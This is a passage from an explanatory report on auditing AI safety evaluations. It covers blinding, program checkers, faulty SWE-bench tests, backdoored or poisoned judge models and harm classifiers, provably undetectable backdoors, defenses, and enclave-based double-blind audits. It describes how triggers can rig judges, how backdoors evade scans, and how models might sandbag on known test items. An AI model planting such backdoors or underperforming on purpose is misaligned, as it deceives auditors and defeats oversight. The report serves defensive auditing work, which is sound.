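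A builder could easily make a tool that scores correctly in these tests and falsifies results only in the official one. The auditor therefore has to disguise the submissions by sending them all under code names, in random order, from the same network address and at the same speed. Submitting the real model more than once under different names also helps. If the tool counts 60 harmful answers under a code name and 19 under the model's own name, the name probably triggers the backdoor.

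The auditor can also mix prepared answers into the real model's replies. Suppose the model's name triggers a backdoor that hides each harmful answer with a probability of 41 in 60. If the auditor includes five prepared harmful answers, the chance that the tool reports all five correctly is 0.3 per cent.

Blinding fails if the answers themselves identify the model, for instance through a phrase that the judge has learned to treat as a sign of a harmless answer. The auditor's prepared answers would not contain the phrase, so the tool would score them correctly. Having people re-score the real answers would still expose the false ratings, because they have no reason to treat the phrase that way. The auditor therefore needs both checks. The prepared answers should also be kept secret and replaced for each audit, in case the tool leaks them.

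### Checking an answer without trusting the program

Re-scoring by people is slow, but a computer can do the checking for some scoring tasks. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed a theory of program checkers, which take an untrusted program and one input and check whether the program's answer to that input is right. With high probability, a checker accepts if the program is correct on every input and rejects if the answer to this input is wrong. If the answer is right but the program is wrong on other inputs, the checker may accept or reject.

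*Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (Kompella and Adleman, 1991) describes a checker for programs that raise a number to a power and keep the remainder after a division, a calculation used in encryption. The checker uses the rule that aᵇ × aᶠ = aᵇ⁺ᶠ. Suppose a program outputs 5 as the remainder when 3⁴ is divided by 7. The correct remainder is 4. The checker picks a random number, say 2, and runs the program on 3² and 3⁶. The program correctly returns 2 and 1. But 5 × 2 is 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 instead of 1, so at least one of the three outputs must be wrong. A program that was wrong on every input could return wrong outputs that fit the rule, so the checker first tests whether the program is right on most inputs.

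Another checker uses blinding. A research-grant summary on Grantome gives the example of a program that decides whether two networks of points and lines are the same apart from their labels. If the program reports that they differ, the checker secretly picks one, shuffles its labels and asks the program whether the result matches the first network. If the networks are the same, the program cannot tell which one the checker picked, so the checker will catch the false report about half the time. The chance that a false report goes undetected for 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

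Kompella and Adleman point out that a checker tests the whole computation, including the hardware and operating system, whereas comparing source code with executables does not. But the theory assumes that earlier questions don't affect the program's answers, so an auditor should restart the program between questions. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) notes that Blum and Kannan's checkers can take longer than the original computation, because they may rerun the program on altered inputs.

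McConnell and colleagues prefer programs that supply a witness with each answer, meaning easily checked evidence that the answer is right. When the task is to factor a large number, the factors themselves serve as the witness, because anyone can multiply them to check. A mathematical proof written in a formal language is also a witness, since a small program can check it line by line. If the witness is valid, the answer is right even if somebody has tampered with the program that produced it.

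Scoring for harm doesn't allow this. McConnell and colleagues observe that nobody can write a checker for a problem that lacks a rigorous definition, and "harmful" has none. They also show that an answer chosen from a fixed list, with no witness, takes as much work to check as to produce. If checking took less work, one could produce the answer by giving the checker every option and keeping the one it accepted. A judge that returns only "harmful" or "harmless" gives this kind of answer. Asking it for an explanation doesn't provide a witness, because a judge can write a plausible explanation for a wrong rating.

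In the worked example, the auditor can therefore write a few lines of code to recount the judge's ratings and compare the total with the threshold of 20, but people still have to check the ratings themselves. Coding tests are an intermediate case. The auditor can rerun a model's program against the test cases to confirm that it passed, but this doesn't show that the test cases were any good.

### Faulty tests in honest tools

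An evaluation's problems and tests can be faulty even after experts have reviewed them. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model has to solve each one by changing the code, and automated tests check whether it succeeded. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138. In one case, the tests required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description didn't mention.

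OpenAI picked problems that its model tended to fail, so that percentage does not apply to all 500. But it amounts to 82 problems, or at least 16 per cent of the full set. The selection also favoured finding tests that were too strict. Tests that accepted bad solutions, and so could give a false pass, would more often be among the problems the model had passed.

OpenAI then recommended another set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the set's 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while teams of five engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. A commenter on the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported a separate audit of the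 whole set that found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. That category is narrower, since a task with weak tests is broken but still solvable.

The engineers judged that weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, were the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the tasks. The figure was 4.1 per cent in the agent review. The backdoor in the worked example needs no larger share than that, so a builder could plant weak tests in the tasks where a chosen model needs them without their number looking unusual.

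OpenAI explains that the original programmers wrote many of the tests to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. It does not suggest that anyone rigged either set. An auditor who finds a discrepancy should therefore reject or correct the result first, and consider intent separately.

Comparing models can help show whether a fault is deliberate. Suppose people re-score several models' answers and find that the tool missed about one in six harmful answers from every model except one, and five in six from that one. The auditor should look closely at the exception. The auditor can also compare the tool's results with those of a second tool from other builders. But an accidental fault can favour one model too. OpenAI found that models which had seen SWE-bench problems during training were more likely to pass the badly specified tests, because they already had the missing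 information.

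## Checking judge models and other trained parts

Known-answer tests and re-scoring show how a judge treats particular answers. An auditor would also like to examine the judge itself, preferably before relying on it, but this is much harder than examining a program. A programmer's rule that skips certain replies is written in the source code, where a reviewer can find it. No single weight in a judge model corresponds to a rule, so a reviewer could read all the weights and still not know how the judge reacts to a particular phrase.

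Harm classifiers and internal probes have the same problem. A harm classifier is usually a smaller model that only labels text safe or unsafe. A probe is a small classifier that takes the tested model's internal numbers as input, for example to detect signs that the model is lying. The trigger for a backdoored probe could be a pattern in those numbers that doesn't show in the answer. People can re-score an answer for harm, but they can't tell from reading it whether the model was lying, so false readings from a lie-detecting probe are harder to catch. But a probe is so small that an auditor with labelled examples and access to the model's internal layers can train a new one with little compute.

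### What a poisoned judge can do

In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when one attacker controls both a judge and a model that it rates. They trained the open model Mistral-7B on 100,000 scored examples to rate answers from 1 to 5. They trained another model, from the Llama 3 family, to put a trigger in every answer. The trigger was a rare word, a writing style or a sentence structure. The judge then rated that model's answers to 80 prompts.

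The results depended heavily on how much of the judge's training the attacker controlled. These are the figures for the rare-word trigger, with 10 per cent of the training examples poisoned:

| What the attacker controls | Who might have this access | Average score before | Average score after | Answers given the top score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text of some examples | Someone who posts on websites that the trainers collect | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1.25% |
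| The text and its scores | A dishonest annotator | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25% |
| The text, the scores and the choice of examples | Whoever supplies the finished weights | 1.51 | 4.90 | 93.8% |

Someone who only posts text on the web cannot decide what score it will get, so Tong and colleagues simulated this attacker by putting the trigger only in answers that had already earned the top score. The style and sentence-structure triggers then failed to raise the average score. But when the attacker was in the annotator's position, the style trigger worked better than the rare-word trigger and raised the average from 2.38 to 4.62. A reviewer who searched the training data for strange words would not find the style trigger.

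*BADJUDGE* is best known for its claim that poisoning 1 per cent of the training data tripled the attacker's score. The main text gives a rise from 1.4 to 4.6, but the detailed results in the appendix show a rise from 2.03 to 4.54, little more than double. Both results assume that the attacker fully controls the poisoned examples and their scores. According to the appendix, the judge also became less reliable on ordinary answers. It gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, for 45 per cent of them before the poisoning and 22.5 per cent afterwards. An auditor who compared the clean and poisoned versions of the judge might have noticed this drop.

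Tong and colleagues poisoned 10 per cent of the training data of a harm classifier, a small safety model from the Llama family, so that it would label unsafe prompts safe if they contained the trigger. The success rate is 89 per cent in the abstract but 82.87 per cent in the results table, and the introduction agrees with the table. The table also shows that the classifier made this mistake 45.03 per cent of the time before the poisoning. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts was 92.72 per cent before and 92.74 per cent after, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

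If the judge in the worked example missed harmful answers at those rates, it would flag about 33 of the 60 before the poisoning and about 10 after it. The model being tested would fail with the original judge and pass with the poisoned one. These experiments used small judges and few prompts, so the exact rates may not apply to the much larger models that often serve as judges now.

### Backdoors that no test can find

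Unlike Tong and colleagues, an auditor doesn't know the triggers, and for some backdoors there is a proof that no practical test would detect them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays another company to train a classifier. Honest training produces a classifier h, while dishonest training produces a classifier h′ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change any input very slightly so that h′ gives the opposite answer.

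They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell h′ from h. In mathematical terms, every test D that runs in a feasible time must satisfy

|Pr[D flags h′] − Pr[D flags h]| ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is the length of the key, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as the key gets longer. A scanner that flagged 90 per cent of these backdoored models would therefore flag almost exactly 90 per cent of clean ones too. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests that can only query the network, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for tests that receive the complete network.

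The black-box proof uses digital signatures. Anyone can check a signature with a public key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can produce one. The dishonest trainer treats part of each input as a message m and the rest as a possible signature s, and adds a signature check to the classifier:

- If s is a valid signature of m, h′ gives whatever answer the trainer chose.
- Otherwise, h′ gives the same answer as h.

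An auditor who found an input on which h′ and h disagree would have found a valid signature without the secret key, so finding the backdoor by testing is at least as hard as forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

This method works on any classifier. It doesn't hide the signature check, so someone who studied the weights might notice it, but they still could not produce an input that triggers it. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help an outsider make new ones, because each message needs its own signature.

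The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for random Fourier features and for a similar one-layer network with a different activation function. The random Fourier features method fills a network's only hidden layer with random numbers and trains just the final layer. The first proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Newer encryption standards rely on related problems. The second proof assumes that it is hard to find a hidden pattern in random data. Neither proof applies to a judge model, which has dozens of layers that all change during training. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept.

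But the attack method is relevant to anyone who pays for training, because a customer could demand a proof that every training step was correct and still receive a backdoored model. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Tipton similarly left the lottery's standard formula alone and replaced its random seed.

### Obfuscated networks and language models

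*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the white-box result to networks of any design, provided the supplier obfuscates the network before delivery. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same job but nobody can understand how it works. A supplier might do this for an innocent reason, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data. The proof assumes a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs of the same size produce identical outputs on every input, nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

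The attacker converts the trained network into a circuit of logic gates and adds a hidden branch. The branch runs only if the input contains a seed s for which G(s) = z, where z is a number stored in the circuit and G is a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches λ random bits into 2λ bits that look random. The attacker chooses a secret seed and stores the matching z. The argument that nobody can detect this has three steps:

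1. Nobody can tell whether z came from the generator or is truly random.
2. If z were truly random, almost certainly no seed would match it, because there are only 2^λ seeds for 2^(2λ) possible values. The branch could never run, and the circuit would behave exactly like a clean one.
3. Obfuscation makes two circuits that behave identically impossible to tell apart. So nobody can tell the backdoored circuit from the clean one.

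A final step turns the obfuscated circuit back into a neural network. The full version also requires a valid signature, to prevent an outsider from reusing a seed found in one triggered input.

For language models, the attacker also needs a way to hide the seed in ordinary text, for example through a pattern of deliberate typing errors. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that such a method exists and call their constructions "purely theoretical". As far as is publicly known, nobody delivers judge models with obfuscated weights today, but an auditor can still refuse any such model as a simple precaution.

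### Triggers learned from poisoned data

These proofs apply to a builder who can change the model or its random numbers directly. An outsider who slips examples into the training data has much less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that such an attacker cannot get the protection of a secret key in cryptography, as long as the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples.

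The attacker labels examples according to a secret rule and trains a model on them, and the model then applies the rule to new inputs. Since this training procedure learns the rule from examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get a working copy of the rule. If the rule is too complicated for any efficient method to learn, the attacker's training won't learn it either, and the backdoor will fail on new inputs.

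Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The simple rule depended on whether the number at one secret position was at least 512. The complicated rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results, and depended on whether the remainder after dividing by 1,024 was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models applied the simple rule correctly 86 to 94 per cent of the time, and the defender's models 85 to 93 per cent. Neither did better than guessing with the complicated rule, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples. Three published backdoors based on sentence structure, style and word patterns gave similar results, with attacker and defender within two percentage points of each other.

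The result is about reconstructing a rule from examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and it depends on the defender having the model's weights and plenty of representative examples. It doesn't show that an auditor can detect a backdoor, find a single trigger or remove the behaviour. It also excludes backdoors that a builder writes directly into the weights. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues, who used cryptographic functions to write such a backdoor into a transformer, the type of network that language models use.

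In the worked example, re-scoring all 1,000 answers would uncover the 41 that the backdoor hid. These are examples of the trigger, and they might be enough to reveal it if it is an odd word they all share. They are probably too few to reveal a subtler trigger, since a defender with 100 trigger examples in Kaneko's first experiment did only slightly better than guessing. In that case, the auditor could use the judge's own ratings to label more examples.

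So it matters who might have planted the backdoor. If the firm that trained the judge is honest but careless about its data, any trigger is a pattern that someone could learn from examples. Kaneko's result doesn't guarantee this if the firm itself is dishonest.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces methods that remove backdoors without detecting them. The paper compares this to washing hands, which removes germs without anyone needing to see them, and credits the comparison to Or Zamir. The methods build on an old technique for correcting faulty programs.

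Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To find 27 + 45 without asking for it directly, a user picks a random number, say 60, and asks the program for 27 + 60 and 45 − 60. The correct answers, keeping two digits, are 87 and 85. The user then asks for 87 + 85 and gets 72, which is the right answer to 27 + 45. All three answers are correct about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the right sum. Rigging the answer to 27 + 45 would gain the program's builder nothing, because the program never receives that question.

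*Oblivious Defense* does something similar with trained models. If the true values follow a straight-line relationship, a user can ask the model about two random points on a line through the input of interest and work out the value there. The user repeats this and takes the median. The model may be malicious in any way, but three conditions must hold:

- **The true answers have a simple structure.** The proofs cover relationships close to a linear or polynomial formula, and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes small decision trees.
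- **The user knows how the inputs are distributed.** For the linear method, they must be spread evenly over a known region.
- **The model is accurate on average.** The user can check this with a modest number of labelled samples.

The basic linear method also magnifies errors. With n input variables, it guarantees an error of at most δ only if the model's own error is below δ/20n on most inputs.

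Harmfulness meets neither of the first two conditions. Nobody has a formula for it or knows how to turn the question of whether one answer is harmful into questions about other, randomly chosen answers. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such methods might one day work on real models.

Adding random noise to the input and averaging the outputs can also disrupt an unknown trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues found in 2022 that this works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor. With text, the closest equivalent would be to have another model paraphrase each answer before the judge sees it. Tong and colleagues reject such edits because they can change what the judge is supposed to assess. This is a smaller problem when the judge is assessing harm than when it is assessing writing style, but a paraphrase could still leave out the detail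 that made an answer dangerous.

### The auditor's options

No method can certify that a judge model from a dishonest builder has no backdoor. The auditor can still reduce the risk, or arrange the test so that a backdoored judge does less damage. The costs below are rough estimates for the worked example.

| Option | Cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the judge | Hours of computing, plus a clean model for comparison | The scan may miss a backdoor written directly into the weights |
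| Repair it | Hours of computing, plus new known-answer tests | Nobody can confirm the repair without knowing the trigger |
| Retrain it | About five hours on four graphics cards, plus up to 1,700 hours of reading | The model that the training starts from may have a backdoor |
| Replace it | A few days of setting up and testing | The new judge may have a backdoor too |
| Use it only to rank answers | About 17 hours of human scoring | A bad judge makes the estimate less precise |

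**Scanning.** Some scanners look for triggers in the text that a judge receives. Tong and colleagues tried one that looks for words that make a sentence unusually improbable. It flagged 93.75 per cent of texts with the rare-word trigger, but also 82.5 per cent of texts without it, which makes it useless in practice. Another had a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, but it found none of the rare-word or style triggers.

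Other scanners examine the model. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with one backdoor learns a second more easily than a clean model does. Its scan gives the suspect model and a clean one artificial triggers and compares how badly each predicts the planted responses. The scan flags the suspect if its error is lower by more than a set threshold. After the repair that follows the scan, the paper reports that triggers work only about 1 per cent of the time and accuracy on clean inputs is about 99 per cent. These headline results do not show how often the scan flags a clean model or passes a backdoored one. The defence is also designed for backdoors that come from training on poisoned data.

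The ideal comparison would be a judge of the same design that is known to be clean, but an auditor who had one could use it in place of the suspect judge. The general-purpose model that the firm trained into its judge is easier to get, but ordinary training as a judge also changes how a model reacts to new examples, so a difference between the two might not come from a backdoor.

Trigger inversion works backwards from a bad output to text that produces it. Most methods work only if the auditor knows the bad output, and here the auditor does, because a judge rigged for a false pass must answer "harmless". Kaneko used an existing inversion tool to collect labelled examples without knowing the rule. These examples were as good as perfectly labelled ones when the rule required one or two particular strings, but most attempts failed when it required ten. Inversion may also find phrases that fool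 a clean judge by accident, since the safety model had a 45 per cent error rate before poisoning. Such phrases wouldn't prove fraud, but they would be a good reason not to use the judge.

Tong and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two backdoored judges trained from the same starting model was a surprisingly effective repair. The attacker's average score fell from 4.9 to 1.62, and none of the attacker's answers got the top score. By comparison, further training on clean examples lowered the average only to 2.79. Averaging was much less effective for judges that choose between two answers. The judge preferred the attacker's answer 22.5 per cent of the time before poisoning, 95 per cent after poisoning, and still 58.8 per cent after averaging.

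They could measure all this because they knew the trigger. An auditor who repairs a judge without knowing the trigger can confirm that it still rates ordinary answers well, but not that the backdoor is gone. Further training may not change the judge at all. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a network into one that gives the same outputs but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. An auditor who saw that the weights never changed would have good reason to be suspicious, though.

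**Retraining.** Most judges start from an existing language model and need only a little more training. Tong and colleagues needed about five hours on four graphics cards. Inspecting the data takes far longer, nearly 1,700 hours for 100,000 examples at one minute each. If 1 per cent of the examples are poisoned, a random sample of 299 will probably include at least one, but the reader also has to recognise it. A poor answer with a score of 5 stands out, but a good answer that contains the trigger and deserves its 5 looks normal.

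The auditor should also choose the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples. The builder first hands over the data and its hash, and then the auditor rolls dice to pick the seed. This prevents the builder from tampering with the randomness, but it doesn't check the starting model, so using one made by the company under audit would be unwise.

**Replacement.** The auditor can also replace the firm's judge with another language model, using the same rating instructions. If the auditor chooses the new judge after the developer has handed over the model under test, the developer has to guess which hidden phrase to teach that model. A phrase planted on public websites could still affect several possible judges, even a whole panel of them. The auditor will also have to measure the new judge's error rate, and its results will not be directly comparable with the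 firm's earlier ones.

The judge can be used only to rank answers. It sorts all 1,000 from most to least harmful, and people then score the top 100 and a random 100 of the other 900 as harmful or not. To estimate the total number of harmful answers, the auditor multiplies the number found in the random sample by nine and adds the number found in the top 100.

With the error rates assumed earlier, an honest judge would put 50 of the 60 harmful answers in the top 100, and the backdoored judge only nine. If the rest are all among the remaining 900, the random sample would contain on average about 1.1 harmful answers with the honest judge and 5.7 with the backdoored one. The estimate averages 60 in both cases, because the random sample accounts for the harmful answers that the judge kept out of the top group. The typical error is about nine answers with the honest judge and 20 with the backdoored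 one, compared with about 15 if people scored 200 answers chosen entirely at random. Even with the backdoored judge, the estimate would reach the failing threshold of 20 about 98 per cent of the time.

For the worked example, replacing the firm's judge and using the new one only for ranking is probably the best use of effort. It takes about as much human work as re-scoring a sample of 200, and the verdict doesn't depend on anyone having trained a judge honestly. If the firm has handed over the weights, the auditor should still run a scan, since a positive result would cast doubt on everything else the firm supplied. If the firm keeps the weights on its own servers, the auditor can't scan or repair the judge but can still replace it or use it only for ranking.

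## Verifying a tool whose code, data or model cannot be shown

The checks described so far work best when the auditor can read the source code, the test items and the judge's weights, but a tool's builders often have good reasons not to share them. A developer who has seen the test items can train its model to refuse them or, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out, to do badly on them and so hide its capabilities.

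The model developer also has secrets to protect. Even the size of a model's files can be sensitive, as McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) point out in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights just to keep a test secret. Evaluators usually send their requests to the developer's servers, under a contract and a promise that the developer won't log them. Even an honest developer can accidentally include those requests in its training data. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models.

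When two parties both keep secrets from an auditor, the auditor may receive only a number, such as 19 harmful answers. The table lists four methods that can provide more, from the weakest to the strongest evidence about what ran.

| Method | What it proves | To whom | On whose word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | A file shown later is the same as the one fixed earlier | Anyone who kept the hash | Nobody's, if the hash function is sound |
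| Review under secrecy | Nothing directly, but a reviewer reports what the files contain | Whoever trusts the reviewer | The reviewer's |
| Attested execution | A program with a known hash ran on known files and gave this result | Anyone who can check the chip's signature | The chip maker's, and sometimes the cloud company's |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated calculation on hidden data gives this result | Anyone who has the proof and the software to check it | Nobody's for the mathematics, but the programmers' for the proof software |

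### Publishing a hash in advance

The firm in the worked example can publish a hash of its test items, called a commitment, before the developer hands over the model. The hash doesn't reveal the items, but the firm can't change them later without producing a different hash. In a dispute, the firm can show the file to an arbitrator, who recomputes the hash.

A plain hash does not hide short or predictable contents. If somebody commits to a count between 0 and 1,000, anyone can hash all 1,001 possibilities and see which one matches. The firm should therefore add a long random string to the file before hashing it, and keep the string secret until it reveals the file.

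With a single hash, the firm has to reveal either everything or nothing. A Merkle tree lets it reveal individual requests. The firm hashes each request separately, with its own random string, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash remains. For 1,000 requests this takes ten rounds. The firm publishes only the final hash, and can later prove that a request was in the set by revealing that request, its random string and up to ten other hashes.

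The auditor could then ask to see 50 of the 1,000 requests, drawn at random after the test. If 41 of the 1,000 contained odd spacing that the developer had trained its model to recognise, the sample would include at least one of them about 88 per cent of the time. The firm would have to retire the 50 requests afterwards.

A commitment takes almost no work to make, but it doesn't show that the tool used the file. The firm could commit to one set of requests and test the model with another.

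### Review by someone bound to secrecy

The oldest solution is to let a third-party reviewer read everything under a confidentiality agreement and report only the conclusions. Britain's Huawei centre worked this way. The auditor has to rely on the reviewer's honesty and skill. The report should also give the hashes of the reviewed files, because the builder could otherwise run different files.

Secrecy also limits how many people can notice a fault. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes a safety test called AILuminate but withholds some of its prompts. Trask and colleagues report that data suppliers wrote these prompts under strict non-disclosure terms, and that MLCommons did not share them widely even with the working groups that defined the hazards. The restrictions that reduced the risk of a leak also left few people able to spot a rigged prompt.

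The forum post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* discusses replacing the human third party with a trusted language model in a "trusted box". If the box released only the model's verdict, the model couldn't leak what it had read. But like a judge model, it could have a backdoor, and a builder who knew the trigger could put it in a source code comment to get a favourable review.

### How attested execution works

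A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a hardware-isolated area designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. Trask and colleagues explain how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new encryption key and encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory.

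A party that wants to send secret files to the enclave first asks for an attestation:

1. While the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control.
2. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys. The chip signs a report containing the hashes, the enclave's public key and a random number chosen by the party that asked. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
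3. The party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of software it has decided to trust.
4. If everything matches, the party encrypts its files so that only this enclave can open them, and sends them.

The third step is meaningful only if the party knows which software the hashes correspond to. It can check this by rebuilding the software from source. The software must also be suitable. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote logins, which would let an administrator change the program after the chip had signed the report.

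The lowest layers of software on the chip are closed source, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that these layers are the same for every customer, so the machine's operator cannot use them to single out a victim. This offers less protection against the manufacturer, which could give every copy a trigger that acts only on a program with a certain hash, just as Tipton's file acted only on certain evenings.

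### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a complete audit around enclaves. They assume that the developer won't share its weights, that the auditor shares its test only with a regulator, and that the computer belongs to somebody neither side trusts. The auditor supplies the test in their design, but an outside firm could take that role. The protocol works as follows:

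1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and data.
2. If the model is too big for the enclave, the developer can send it to a separate enclave that makes a compressed copy, with fewer bits for each weight. That enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions.
3. A new enclave starts for the audit, creates its keys and provides an attestation.
4. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and data.
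5. The enclave decrypts the files and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the rest of the enclave. The test produces one overall result.
6. The enclave signs a statement linking the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the result. It publishes this in a public log and shuts down.
7. When the developer later offers the model to users, it runs in another enclave, which stops if the model's hash differs from the audited one. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the audit result.

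The last step matters because a developer could otherwise pass the audit with one model and sell another.

Allowing only one result also limits leaks. A count between 0 and 1,000 can carry at most ten bits of information, so even a backdoored test could leak almost nothing about the weights through its result.

The sixth step of the published pseudocode has a mistake. According to the text, the signed statement covers the result, but the pseudocode signs only the two hashes and publishes the result separately. If a programmer followed it literally, whoever passed the result to the log could change a 60 to a 19 without invalidating the signature. Adding the result to the signed data fixes this, but somebody has to read the enclave's program to notice the problem.

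### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested the protocol with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors without graphics chips. They compressed the model to four bits per weight and ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For comparison, they ran the same model without an enclave and a more precise version on a graphics chip. They measured speed in tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model produces one at a time.

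| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost $5.80, about 48 times the graphics chip's $0.12. The paper gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the graphics chip with an ordinary processor without an enclave, which cost $2.61.

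A small audit is cheap even at 48 times the price. If the model in the worked example were this size and wrote 300 tokens per reply, its 1,000 replies would cost about $17 in the enclave and 36 cents on the graphics chip. The delay is a bigger problem, since the replies would take about 45 hours in the enclave and 25 minutes on the chip.

Most of the slowdown comes from using ordinary processors. The enclave reduced the speed by only a tenth, although it doubled the price because it needed a larger machine. The enclave doesn't explain the lower MMLU score. The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent inside it and 52.6 per cent outside, a difference that could easily be chance with 500 questions. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap between 51.4 and 58.9 per cent to lower precision and a difference in how much text the model could take in at once.

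This gap is a reason for caution about the second step of the protocol. The signed statement shows that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. If the full model gives harmful answers that the compressed one doesn't, the developer could get a genuine certificate that provides little evidence about the model it sells.

### Enclaves on graphics chips

Enclaves on graphics chips can now reduce the overhead well below the factor of about five that Schnabl and colleagues expected, and they can span several chips, which was not yet possible when the researchers wrote. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports that an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip added less than 1 per cent to the response time of a model with 32 billion parameters when the inputs were long. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system for running models in such enclaves. For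 a Llama model with eight billion parameters, OpenPcc's own checks and encryption added a single-digit percentage to the graphics chip's working time, on top of any overhead from the hardware protection.

Some auditors also want to see a model's internal numbers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that this is important for finding risks that don't show in the outputs. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, combines an enclave with a standard interface that gives evaluators useful measurements without the raw weights, and a controlled exit that limits how much information can leave. This limit is needed because internal measurements can carry far more than ten bits, and a dishonest evaluator might use enough of them to reconstruct part of the model. The proposal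 describes three ways of arranging the facility so that trust falls on different parties. It describes the enclave hardware as ready for use, but the interface has yet to be built and tested.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tried something similar with GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia chips. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the platform, the enclave slowed the work by 33 to 38 per cent, compared with 5 to 7 per cent in ordinary use. A graphics chip normally replays a recorded series of instructions for each token. The code that copies out the model's internal numbers doesn't run during a replay, so the processor has to send hundreds of instructions one by one. The enclave delays each one because it encrypts the connection.

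Those percentages compare the slow method inside an enclave with the same method outside it. In McCann-Sayles and Verma's timings for another model, a normal run without an enclave took 0.445 seconds, while copying out internal numbers inside an enclave took 2.168 seconds. An auditor can therefore expect the whole inspection to take nearly five times as long as a normal run.

### The double-blind test of a Gemini model

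In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. In a double-blind evaluation, the developer doesn't see the test and the evaluator doesn't see the model's weights. PySyft, software developed by the non-profit OpenMined, coordinated the test. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the background. Anthropic and the British AI Safety Institute had tried PySyft in 2024, but only with public material, namely the old language model GPT-2 and a few questions from a biology dataset.

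The 2026 tests used real confidential material. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, running on a single H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, tested it with AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. The technical report by Trask and colleagues gives no scores because the aim was to show that the method works.

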